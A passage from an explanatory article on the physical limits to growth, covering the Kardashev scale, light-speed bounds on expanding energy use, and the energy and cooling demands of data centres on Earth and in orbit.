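With hyperbolic growth, the height of the ceiling hardly affects when output reaches it. If growth starts at 3.4% and *B* is 0.55, output reaches 1,000 times its present level only about a year before it would become infinite.

### The Sun, the stars and the speed of light

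In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III the output of its galaxy. Kardashev calculated that 1% annual growth in energy use would take humanity to Type II in 3,200 years.

To capture all of the Sun's energy, people would have to surround it with a swarm of orbiting collectors, as the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960. Energy use could then grow further only by drawing on other stars, and the time it takes to reach them would limit how fast it could grow.

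If people expand in every direction at the speed of light, *c*, then after *t* years they have reached a sphere with a volume of

(4/3)π(*ct*)³.

Stars are spread fairly evenly over short distances, so the energy available to an expanding civilisation grows at most with the cube of time. Cubic growth has an annual rate of 3/*t*, with *t* in years, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. Exponential growth at any constant rate would eventually exceed this limit. Growth is slower still on larger scales because the Milky Way is a disc only about 1,000 light years thick. Once the settled region is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars reached grows roughly with the square of time.

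Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the speed of light would limit growth. For energy use to grow at the rate *r*, the radius of the settled region must grow at *r*/3, so its edge reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3*c*/*r*. At 15% growth, that radius is 20 light years, and the stars within it give out about 130 times as much energy as the Sun. At 1% growth, it is 300 light years, and the stars within it give out about 440,000 times as much energy as the Sun.

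Energy use can keep rising after that point, but no longer exponentially. For output to grow faster than energy use, people would have to get ever more value from each unit of energy, as they would on Earth with a fixed physical base.

### Data centres on Earth and in orbit

Nachtrieb and Smith report that electricity use by data centres has grown by 12.7% a year since 2015 and by 15% a year over the latest five years of data. If that pace has continued since 2024, data centres now use almost 2% of the world's electricity. The paper attributes all of this to AI, but its figures cover all data centres. Early in 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for only 10–20% of data-centre electricity use.

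Several companies want to move some of this computing into orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and collecting it uses no land. In early 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and gave progress towards a Type II civilisation as one reason. The start-up Lonestar Data Holdings has similar ambitions. As of April 2026, Nachtrieb and Smith described such projects as plans.

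Orbital computing would avoid the Earth's heat limit, because only the results return to Earth. But the computers would need radiators to cool them, since a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A two-sided radiator at 60°C can shed at most about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre. Matching the power use of all data centres in 2024, about 48 gigawatts on average, would require at least 34 square kilometres of radiators and about 140 square kilometres of solar panels that convert a quarter of the light they receive.

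The practical attraction of orbital data centres is that companies could add computing power without waiting for land, cooling water or connections to crowded electricity grids. Reducing waste heat on Earth is not yet a reason to build them. Data centres on Earth release about 0.25% of the heat that people produce, so moving them all to orbit would offset less than two months of growth in world energy use at its 2025 rate.
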